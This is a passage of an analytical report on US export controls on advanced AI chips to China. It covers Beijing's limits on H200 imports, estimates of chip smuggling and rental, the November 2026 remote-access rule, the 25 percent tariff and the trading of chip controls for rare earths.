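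Prices suggest that Chinese companies share this preference. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,000 per chip, including a share of the server, or three times the price of an Ascend 950DT for twice the arithmetic speed. After four years of controls, Chinese companies still wanted American chips. Beijing had also helped cause the scarcity that raised the H200's price.

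### Beijing's limits on American chips

Huang's prediction about purchases was tested directly in 2026, when Washington allowed sales of the H200 and Beijing held most of them back. In August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had "restricted" some of those sales. CNA cites a July report that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials reportedly wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

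Beijing is thus letting in American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Amodei's account fits this policy better than Huang's. A country that rations imports to protect its own industry is unlikely to become dependent on them just because the seller is willing to supply them. Chinese companies might have become dependent if they had been free to choose. When BIS restricted rented compute in November, Martin Lau of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

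Chinese companies have been less particular about quality than Huang suggested. In AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025), he says that Nvidia cannot degrade the chips it sells to China because the Chinese "won't accept that". Yet CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with American rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price. Beijing may still block the cards, but if it lets them in, the purchase would show that American companies can still sell a great deal to China without offering their more powerful chips.

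Beijing's conduct also supports part of Huang's argument. If officials believed that imports made no difference to Huawei, they would have good reason to accept every H200 on offer and use the compute while Huawei improved. Their reluctance suggests that, like Huang, they expect American competition to slow China's chip industry. Amodei may therefore underestimate how much unrestricted sales would hinder China's effort to build its own chips, even if he is right that it is determined to do so. Beijing may also be limiting imports because it suspects hidden backdoors or wants to bargain for better chips, so its restrictions are only indirect evidence of how much imports would hurt Huawei.

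Huang's proposal to sell chips to China works only if Beijing allows the purchases. Beijing will limit them if it sees the sales as a way to keep China dependent, and Lutnick made that strategy harder to carry out by announcing it in public.

### What China would have done without the controls

China sought self-sufficiency in chips before the AI chip controls. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published the following year, set a target of producing 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in October 2018, seven months before Washington blacklisted the company and four years before the first AI chip rule. China would almost certainly have had a domestic AI chip industry even without that rule.

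Without the export controls, China's state chip fund might have been smaller. Beijing added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The third was the largest, which is consistent with a response to the controls, but the second was also much larger than the first. Washington had already acted against the Chinese telecom companies ZTE and Huawei by 2019, so even the second fund may partly reflect American pressure. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the funds grew because of an existing trend or in reaction to that pressure.

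The earlier self-sufficiency drive also did more to fund Chinese chips than to find customers for them. If Huang's figure is right, Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, so Chinese internet companies were buying American chips while their government subsidized alternatives. Beijing began pressing them to avoid Nvidia's China-market chips in 2025, after Washington had cut off one chip after another. The state already wanted a supplier that Washington could not cut off, and the controls gave private companies a reason to want one too. The controls probably made the most difference to demand, and on that point the early start of the self-sufficiency drive does least to support Amodei.

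Lifting the controls would not restore the earlier market. Gerard DiPippo of RAND, quoted by CSIS, expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the wider economy stays weak. Chinese companies also know that an American export license may last only months.

### How large the stimulus would have to be

Whether refusing to sell chips to China leaves it with more or fewer of them depends on Huawei's size and on how much the refusal raises its output. Suppose the United States could sell China 880,000 H200s a year, Beijing would accept them, and refusing to sell would raise Huawei's output by 10 percent. At Huawei's present size, China would gain fewer than 90,000 H100-equivalents a year from the refusal and lose 880,000. The gain would equal the loss only if Huawei's output without the ban reached 8.8 million H100-equivalents a year, ten times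 what it makes now. If the refusal raised Huawei's output by 50 percent, the two would be equal at 1.76 million, twice its present output.

Nobody has measured that percentage. The 49 percent increase in research spending after 2007 can't be used in its place, because more research may not produce proportionally more chips. While memory and equipment limit Huawei's production, the percentage is probably small, so a ban on finished chips leaves China with less compute for now. The percentage could grow toward the end of the decade if Chinese memory becomes plentiful and Huawei needs customers more than parts. The calculation also assumes that each imported H200 adds to China's supply without displacing a domestic chip. That is reasonable while Huawei sells everything it makes, but if imports began to replace Ascends, the calculation would overstate how much compute a ban denies China.

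By then the H200 may no longer be good enough to keep Chinese developers dependent, as Huang intends. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. If it doubles the 950's performance, its TPP will be about 16,000, slightly above the H200's. Washington would then have to license something better, and the limit of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule leaves little room for that. Villasenor's proposal to sell highly capable chips but not the best ones therefore requires a limit that rises as Huawei's chips improve. Each increase would give China more compute immediately, but the effect on Huawei would depend on whether Beijing lets the chips in.

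## Chips that reach Chinese users by smuggling or rental

Many chips covered by a ban on sales to China still reach Chinese users. Some arrive by diversion, the illegal movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it has no license. Others stay in data centers abroad, where Chinese companies use them over the internet. Critics of the controls cite this leakage as proof that the policy fails, while supporters cite it as a reason for better enforcement.

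Leakage reduces the security benefit of a control, because a smuggled chip can train a model just as well as a licensed one. It also reduces the revenue Nvidia loses, since somebody paid for the chip before it went to China. But honest exporters still pay for checks and paperwork and lose business to dishonest ones, Beijing still retaliates, and Chinese companies still have a reason to switch to Huawei. A leaky control can therefore do more harm than good even where a tight one would be worthwhile.

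### How leakage affects the price

In *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate from CSIS, the finance professor Marco Macchiavelli lists circumvention among the unanswered questions about whether export controls work. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that controls should be judged by whether they raise costs and cause delays. They report that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips.

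At double the price, the control works like a 100 percent tariff on the diverted part of a buyer's supply. If a buyer gets a share *s* of its chips this way and the rest at the normal price,

average price = normal price × (1 + s)

Suppose a chip normally costs $30,000 and a company has $300 million to spend.

| Share of chips diverted | Average price | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 10,000 |
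| One tenth | $33,000 | about 9,100 |
| One third | $40,000 | 7,500 |
| All | $60,000 | 5,000 |

A company that buys a third of its chips from smugglers at $60,000 each, and the rest legally at $30,000, gets a quarter fewer chips for its money than if it bought them all legally. This average understates how much the control discourages expansion, because every additional chip costs $60,000 once the company has used up its legal supply. Unlike a tariff, the extra $30,000 goes to smugglers instead of a government, which rewards them for continuing.

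The size of the markup is also evidence of how well a control works. If diversion were easy, smugglers would undercut one another until the markup barely covered their costs. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within months. Stricter enforcement or growing demand for compute could explain the increase. Rich companies with no good alternative may buy many chips even at high prices, so a high price doesn't mean that few chips get through.

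### Estimates of the scale

Successful smuggling leaves few records, so every estimate of the total involves much inference. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right, smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a middle estimate of 10 percent.

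Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Leaving out chips rented abroad, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute at the median, though the share could be as low as a fifth or well over half. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, losing a third of its compute would have put China only about two months further behind.

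The research company SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million chips if each draws 1,000 watts, like Nvidia's B200, or 2.1 million if each draws 700 watts, like the H200. The number of chips is considerably lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

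China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as different rules for recording a shipment's origin. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS used public documents and trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million altogether.

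Criminal cases involve much larger sums. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in what Reuters calls a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Diario TI points out that the $2.5 billion is what an intermediary company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only a few weeks, so the total sent to China may be higher, but the $2.5 billion is not a proven value of smuggled goods. In October the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Neither case has led to a conviction.

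### Remote access and why it was legal

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips without owning them or bringing them into China. With remote access, the developer rents chips in a foreign data center, sends them data and instructions over the internet, and receives the results.

American regulators long treated renting out chips remotely as a service, not an export. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover computational capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting counted. In May 2025 it warned exporters about data centers that train models for Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule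 And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS called such work a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag requires an exporter to investigate but does not ban the export.

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill had not become law when BIS acted in November.

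The rental business grew quickly. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-center capacity over a few years. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the construction to demand from ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Rented chips have one advantage for American security over smuggled or licensed ones, because Washington can press the data center to end the service. Anyone who wants Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology should therefore prefer renting to selling. But renting also gave those developers access to chips newer than the H200, including Blackwell chips.

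### What the November 2026 rule requires

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16, took effect three days later. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out what this means in H200s:

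12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is less than one percent of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site. Data centers that share work over a network count together. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it considers them less dangerous.

The requirement also covers chips that a data center already has. A center must get a license before it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future supplies. Chip sellers must also find out who a data center's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

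A separate provision targets diversion. Suppliers now need licenses for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The exemption for American companies there depends on monthly reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could still rent compute from one, so the rule may move some business to the United States instead of ending it. Supporters may not mind much, since American officials can monitor a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

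BIS also says that since 2023 an older rule has forbidden unlicensed rentals when a Chinese company is a data center's main user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable". Those claims could expose data centers to penalties for contracts that BIS's guidance had seemed to allow. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia had told data center operators earlier in November that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China.

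The announcement states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026), a commentary for National Review, cites reports that the Commerce Department had favored a more lenient approach. Stuttaford welcomes the rule but warns that Beijing may retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths.

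### Megaspeed and Nvidia's new position

The Megaspeed affair probably hastened its release. BIS issued the rule four days after the affair led Jensen Huang to resign, though the House had passed its own bill on remote access ten months earlier.

Megaspeed's main business was renting out computing power, which appeared to be legal until November. Separately, the Wall Street Journal has alleged that Megaspeed sent about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors into China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Such shipments would be illegal, and their alleged value is nearly four times the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies wrongdoing.

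Huang told two House committees in a closed session on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), the Justice and Commerce Departments say Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Both statements could be true, because a company may stop selling to a customer without proof of wrongdoing.

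The testimony mattered more to the wider argument about smuggling. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of it. *"Willful blindness": GOP chair rips Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang "recanted" that position. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said, more narrowly, that Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's.

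Nvidia had announced new compliance measures the day before the hearing. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting AI compute to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking a chip's identity and location. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, but Nvidia sells millions a year. The software can help detect smuggling, but knowing a chip's location is not enough to identify who is renting it. Nvidia is also appointing a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and says it will apply the November rule worldwide.

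The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips and reports of suspected diversion. Nvidia has opposed making such checks compulsory. Reuters reported in late November that the scandal had given the bill new momentum and that Congress might include it in the annual defense bill, expected to pass in December.

### Objections to the rule

Beijing protested at once, but companies and governments in other countries bear much of the burden. A Malaysian data center may now need one American license to buy chips and another to serve a large Chinese customer. The rule also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Related changes will immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel unless BIS has already approved them. Defenders can reply that the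 rule is more selective than the worldwide licensing plan it replaced. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it does not ban American chips in allied countries. Malaysia was already moving toward closer supervision. The Vanguard USA reported that its trade minister had said a week earlier that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

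The objection about jurisdiction is harder to answer. A data center in Thailand that bought its chips legally may now need Washington's permission to accept a customer from Shanghai, even though no goods cross a border. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since a company that may not buy a chip should not be able to rent the same computing power. That is a good security argument, but it doesn't establish that BIS has the legal authority to impose the rule. WilmerHale notes that the agency had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could use that request to Congress against BIS.

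Cloud companies, including American ones with data centers abroad, will lose business. Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of both Oracle and Google. As with chip sales, the loss will probably be modest while compute is scarce and larger in a glut, when data centers built mainly for Chinese customers would lose the most. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, considers the restriction worthwhile. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

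American policy is somewhat inconsistent. BIS has approved up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s for a single Chinese company to install in China, yet a Malaysian data center needs a license to rent that company 800 of them. Requiring a license for rentals makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China at all.

Restricting rentals could also increase smuggling. As National Law Review observes, companies had little reason to divert chips while they could apparently serve Chinese customers legally from abroad. If those customers now turn to the black market, the markup will rise and make smuggling more profitable. The licenses for the five high-risk countries are meant to prevent this, but BIS will have to enforce them as the incentive to violate them grows. BIS will at least know more than before, because chip sellers must now obtain customer checks from data centers. ChinaTalk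 called for checks of this kind, and named remote access and smuggling as the two largest unknowns in its count of Chinese compute.

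## Licenses sold for a fee or traded for concessions

Smugglers weaken export controls, but the U.S. government can also relax them in return for something. Since the summer of 2025, it has asked American chipmakers for money and China for minerals. If a chip is too dangerous to sell freely, it is hard to see why a payment or a shipment of minerals should make the sale acceptable.

### The 15 percent and 25 percent payments

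In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for China in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing that any government request for a share of the revenue might expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

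Very little money was at stake in the end. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the H20 under the August licenses, so the government's share would have been

$60 million × 15% = $9 million

Whether Nvidia paid even that is unclear.

The fee rose when Trump approved H200 exports to China in December 2025. Jensen Huang described the negotiation to congressional investigators a year later, and Congress published the transcript on December 4, 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, Trump first asked for half the revenue, Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25 percent.

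This time the administration found a way to collect the fee. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, Nvidia ships it to the United States for inspection, customs charges a 25 percent import duty, and the chip then goes to China. The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule therefore also brings the chip into the United States, where the government can tax it.

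For months, the duty applied to almost no shipments. Nvidia (2026) reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, or under $890 million, in the quarter that ended on July 26. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter. The duty on those chips came to about $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value on import.

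### Whether Washington may charge for a license

Article I of the US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court has kept that exception narrow. In 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the cargo's value rather than on the services the ship received at the harbor. A fee set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application.

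The administration could have defended the 15 percent share by calling the payment voluntary, though a company that cannot sell without a license is poorly placed to refuse. It could also have pointed out that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the constitutional ban might not cover it. But the ban on license fees would still have applied, because it covers chips wherever they come from.

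Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators on December 2, 2026 that he had warned the company about giving a share of its proceeds directly to the government, according to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Teter saw no legal basis for such a payment, and the administration then devised the 25 percent tariff.

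A tariff has a firmer legal basis because the Constitution allows taxes on imports, and a 1962 law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump used that law in January 2026 to tax a narrow class of advanced chips, exempting several uses, including American data centers. A critic can reply that this is in effect an export tax. The H200s bound for China enter the United States only because another American rule requires it, and they leave within weeks. American customs law also normally refunds nearly all of a duty when the importer re-exports the goods. With that refund, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from Nvidia.

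Routing the chips through the United States creates an import to tax, but it also weakens one of the government's defenses, because the chips then leave from an American state. A court might look at what the tariff does instead of what the government calls it. The company that pays the tariff is the obvious plaintiff, but it needs the same government to approve its licenses.

### Two opposite objections to the fee

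ITIF, which predicts that lost chip sales would sharply reduce research, welcomed the H200 decision but criticized the fee. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that every dollar the Treasury takes leaves less for designing the next generation of American chips, while Beijing is giving its own chipmakers tens of billions.

The complaint is correct about the direction of the fee's effect, but the effect is small. Six hundred million dollars is about 2 percent of the $28.1 billion that Nvidia returned to its shareholders in the same quarter, so the fee is unlikely to have forced it to give up a research project. The fee also doesn't seem to have made Nvidia's chips less competitive against Huawei's, because Nvidia reports that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The fee would be a greater burden on a chipmaker with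 thinner margins.

People who consider the chips dangerous object for a different reason. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom ITIF quotes and disagrees with, said that H200 sales risk "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". The payment seems to have no place in a security policy, however dangerous the chips are. If Warren is right, giving the government a quarter of the price doesn't reduce the danger, since the chip trains the same models whether or not Nvidia has paid. If the danger is slight, the government has no good reason to require the license.

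That reasoning leaves out a middle case, in which a sale does some harm but less than it earns. Economists then recommend a tax equal to the harm, and the fee might be defensible as such a tax.

### Whether the fee works as a tax on harm

A tax on harm helps by stopping sales that do more damage than they are worth. The 25 percent tariff probably stops very few. Nvidia's average gross margin is 75 percent, so a chip that sells for $30,000 costs around $7,500 to make. A tariff on the full price takes another $7,500 and leaves $15,000 in gross profit, so Nvidia would still want to make the sale.

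In the earlier example of chips sold in batches, a tax equal to the harm made the company stop at three batches instead of five. If the government takes a quarter of the profit, every profitable batch stays profitable, so the company sells all five. The government collects $7.5 billion of the $30 billion profit, and the harm is still $25 billion.

The tariff has more effect during a shortage. If an American customer will pay $30,000 for a chip made from the same scarce memory, a Chinese buyer has to pay $40,000 for Nvidia to receive as much after the tariff. The tariff then diverts some chips to American buyers, but only while supply is tight, regardless of how great the security risk is at the time.

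The duty also does not depend on how dangerous a sale is. A sale to Didi, the ride-hailing company, would incur the same duty as a sale of the same chip to Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If a glut pushed the price from $32,000 to $24,000, the duty would fall from $8,000 to $6,000, even though the chip would be just as capable and China could afford more of them.

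One could still defend the fee as compensation. If a chip does $5,000 of harm and the Treasury receives $7,500, Americans in general come out ahead. Spending the money on defense might even be a good use of it, since Alekseev and Lin found direct support for the defense industry far more effective than trade policy. But the duty goes into general federal revenue, and $600 million is less than a thousandth of what the United States spends on its military in a year. The administration also hasn't published any estimate of harm from which it derived the 25 percent, which by Huang's account came out of haggling.

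A fee also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales and makes every approval easier to suspect. Minval Politika reports that Huang told the investigators the White House had invited Nvidia to contribute to a new ballroom and the board had approved $25 million. Permission to sell the H200 came little more than a month later. Huang denied any connection, and the published material contains no evidence of one. The suspicion would be harder to sustain if licenses depended only on a published test of security risk.

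### How chips became tied to rare earths

China has traded access to minerals, including rare earths, for easier chip rules. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, aircraft and weapons, and China dominates their supply. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by four CSIS researchers, traces how US and Chinese export controls became entangled during 2025.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
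|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs steeply; stops H20 sales | Requires licenses for several rare earths |
| May 2025 | Warns against Huawei's Ascend chips; restricts chip-design software and ethane | Stops rare-earth exports |
| June–July 2025 | Lifts the May restrictions; allows H20 sales | Agrees to license rare earths again |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces rare-earth controls that reach beyond China |
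| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the new controls for a year |

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that some of these measures had little to do with security. Washington restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics, to have something to concede, and lost no protection when it lifted the restriction. By contrast, the administration cited national security when it stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again as part of a settlement over minerals.

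According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce of late 2025 produced a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the results, including a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to January 10, 2027. By early November American officials were complaining that magnets were arriving more slowly than China had promised.

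The rule on rented compute came three days before the leaders' third meeting, in Shenzhen. The stakes for China were high because the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Yet neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

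### Controls as bargaining counters

The argument for bargaining is that the United States gains when it trades a control for a concession worth more. Suppose a control prevents $5 billion of harm and costs American companies $3 billion in profit. Keeping it is worth $2 billion, so any concession worth more than that would justify giving it up. A government that refuses to trade any control forgoes such gains. ITIF also wants Washington to bargain, but its goal is to use the trade talks to make Beijing let American chips in.

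The June 2025 bargain restarted rare earth shipments, which mattered to many more American factories than the H20 did. It is less clear that chips were the cause, because Washington also lifted several other restrictions. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that Beijing's controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". On that reading, China had the leverage, and the H20 was one of the concessions it won.

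It is a mistake to judge each trade of chip controls for minerals as if it were the last. If Beijing can remove a chip control by withholding minerals, it has a reason to withhold them again. In October 2025 it announced much broader rare-earth controls than in April, and within weeks Washington suspended its subsidiary rule. Washington had provoked the October round, so the episode doesn't prove that concessions invite pressure, but it is what one would expect if they do.

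CSIS worries most about American credibility with allies. An ally that restricts its own companies at Washington's request accepts lost sales because it believes the danger is real. The Netherlands did this with ASML's chipmaking machines, after BIS had asserted authority over them. If Washington may later trade the same kind of control for soybeans or magnets, the ally must wonder whether its companies gave up business for security or for an American trade deal. CSIS adds that the truce stopped nearly all new American controls that might affect China, including any that security required. That pause lasted about a year, until the November 2026 rule.

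Bargaining also draws in industries that have no stake in chip exports. A carmaker that runs out of magnets can tell the White House exactly how many workers it has sent home, but the harm from a shipment of H200s is uncertain, years away and spread over everyone. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that he would ask him to "do more for our farmers". Once chips, magnets and crops are part of one negotiation, every industry China can hurt or reward has a reason to lobby for looser chip rules. Makers of other controlled goods can also ask for the terms Nvidia got.

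Customers threatened with export restrictions also remember the threat after it ends. The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, but CSIS reports that Beijing responded by moving funding to Chinese software companies, and that its urgency continued after Washington lifted the restrictions. Bown describes the same reaction among governments generally. A control that Washington imposes for a month to gain a concession can therefore cause American companies to lose customers for years, without keeping anything dangerous out of China.

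### What the Cold War partners refused to do

The historical record is more mixed than CSIS suggests in writing that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" before this decade. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, through an informal body in Paris called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States also had its own controls, which it used freely as rewards and punishments.

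*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Carter's advisers wanted to influence Moscow by limiting sales of oil-exploration equipment and ordinary computers, which CoCom allowed. At other times the State Department favored relaxing controls to encourage arms-control agreements. American companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it impossible to plan, and Nvidia's supporters now make a similar complaint.

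Carter and Reagan wanted changes in Soviet conduct, whereas Washington now seeks rare-earth licenses and a share of revenue. An arms treaty can offset the security lost by giving up a technological advantage. A rare-earth license or a share of revenue mostly cannot, although magnets for American weapons come close. CoCom's other members also refused to let it become "a political instrument", which partly protected the common control list from American bargaining. No partners protect the AI chip controls in this way, because they began as an American measure and the president can change them alone.

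Exceptions also spread under CoCom. Members could ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach an army. During the détente of the 1970s, the number of exceptions rose into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did its allies, and some stopped seeking permission. French companies broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. Japan's Toshiba, which had earlier refused such sales, then did the same, and its machines helped to make Soviet submarines quieter.

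The Soviet Union had little to withhold in retaliation for CoCom's export controls. It sold few goods that Western factories could not buy elsewhere, so CoCom's members risked losing export sales but not running short of parts. China can cause such shortages, which makes chip controls riskier to keep and more tempting to trade away.

### What retaliation has cost, and the threat of November 2026

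Beijing responded most directly to the chip controls in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and mines more than a third of its antimony, according to US government estimates cited by The Business Times. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025. Its rare-earth controls of April 2025 hurt more countries because they applied to buyers everywhere.

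Japan's experience indicates what a longer stoppage could do. China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, in a separate dispute. CSIS calculates that over the next two months, shipments of the controlled goods to Japan fell by 43 percent, and shipments of rare earths by 78 percent. Japanese companies process many of these metals for American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers, so Beijing can hurt American industry by restricting exports to Japan.

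American companies have also lost business to licensing delays at home. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 percent said BIS took more than 180 days on average to review a license, and 54 percent said they had lost business as a result. Companies that want faster licenses have an incentive to report such losses, and the survey doesn't show how much of the delay came from the negotiations with China.

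A newer danger is Decree 835, which China's cabinet issued in April 2026. It lets the authorities punish companies and people who help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers improper, including export controls. On November 30 three American agencies warned that this and five related decrees could expose executives and their close relatives to criminal charges or bans on leaving China, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches*. Beijing has so far used the decree to obstruct European investigations of two Chinese companies.

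Beijing has shown that it will retaliate when it chooses. On August 5, 2026, it responded to a series of American restrictions, some on AI and chips, by tightening its review of drone parts bound for the United States, opening a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and banning dealings with seven American organizations (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). These measures inconvenienced the companies concerned but were much milder than halting rare earth exports.

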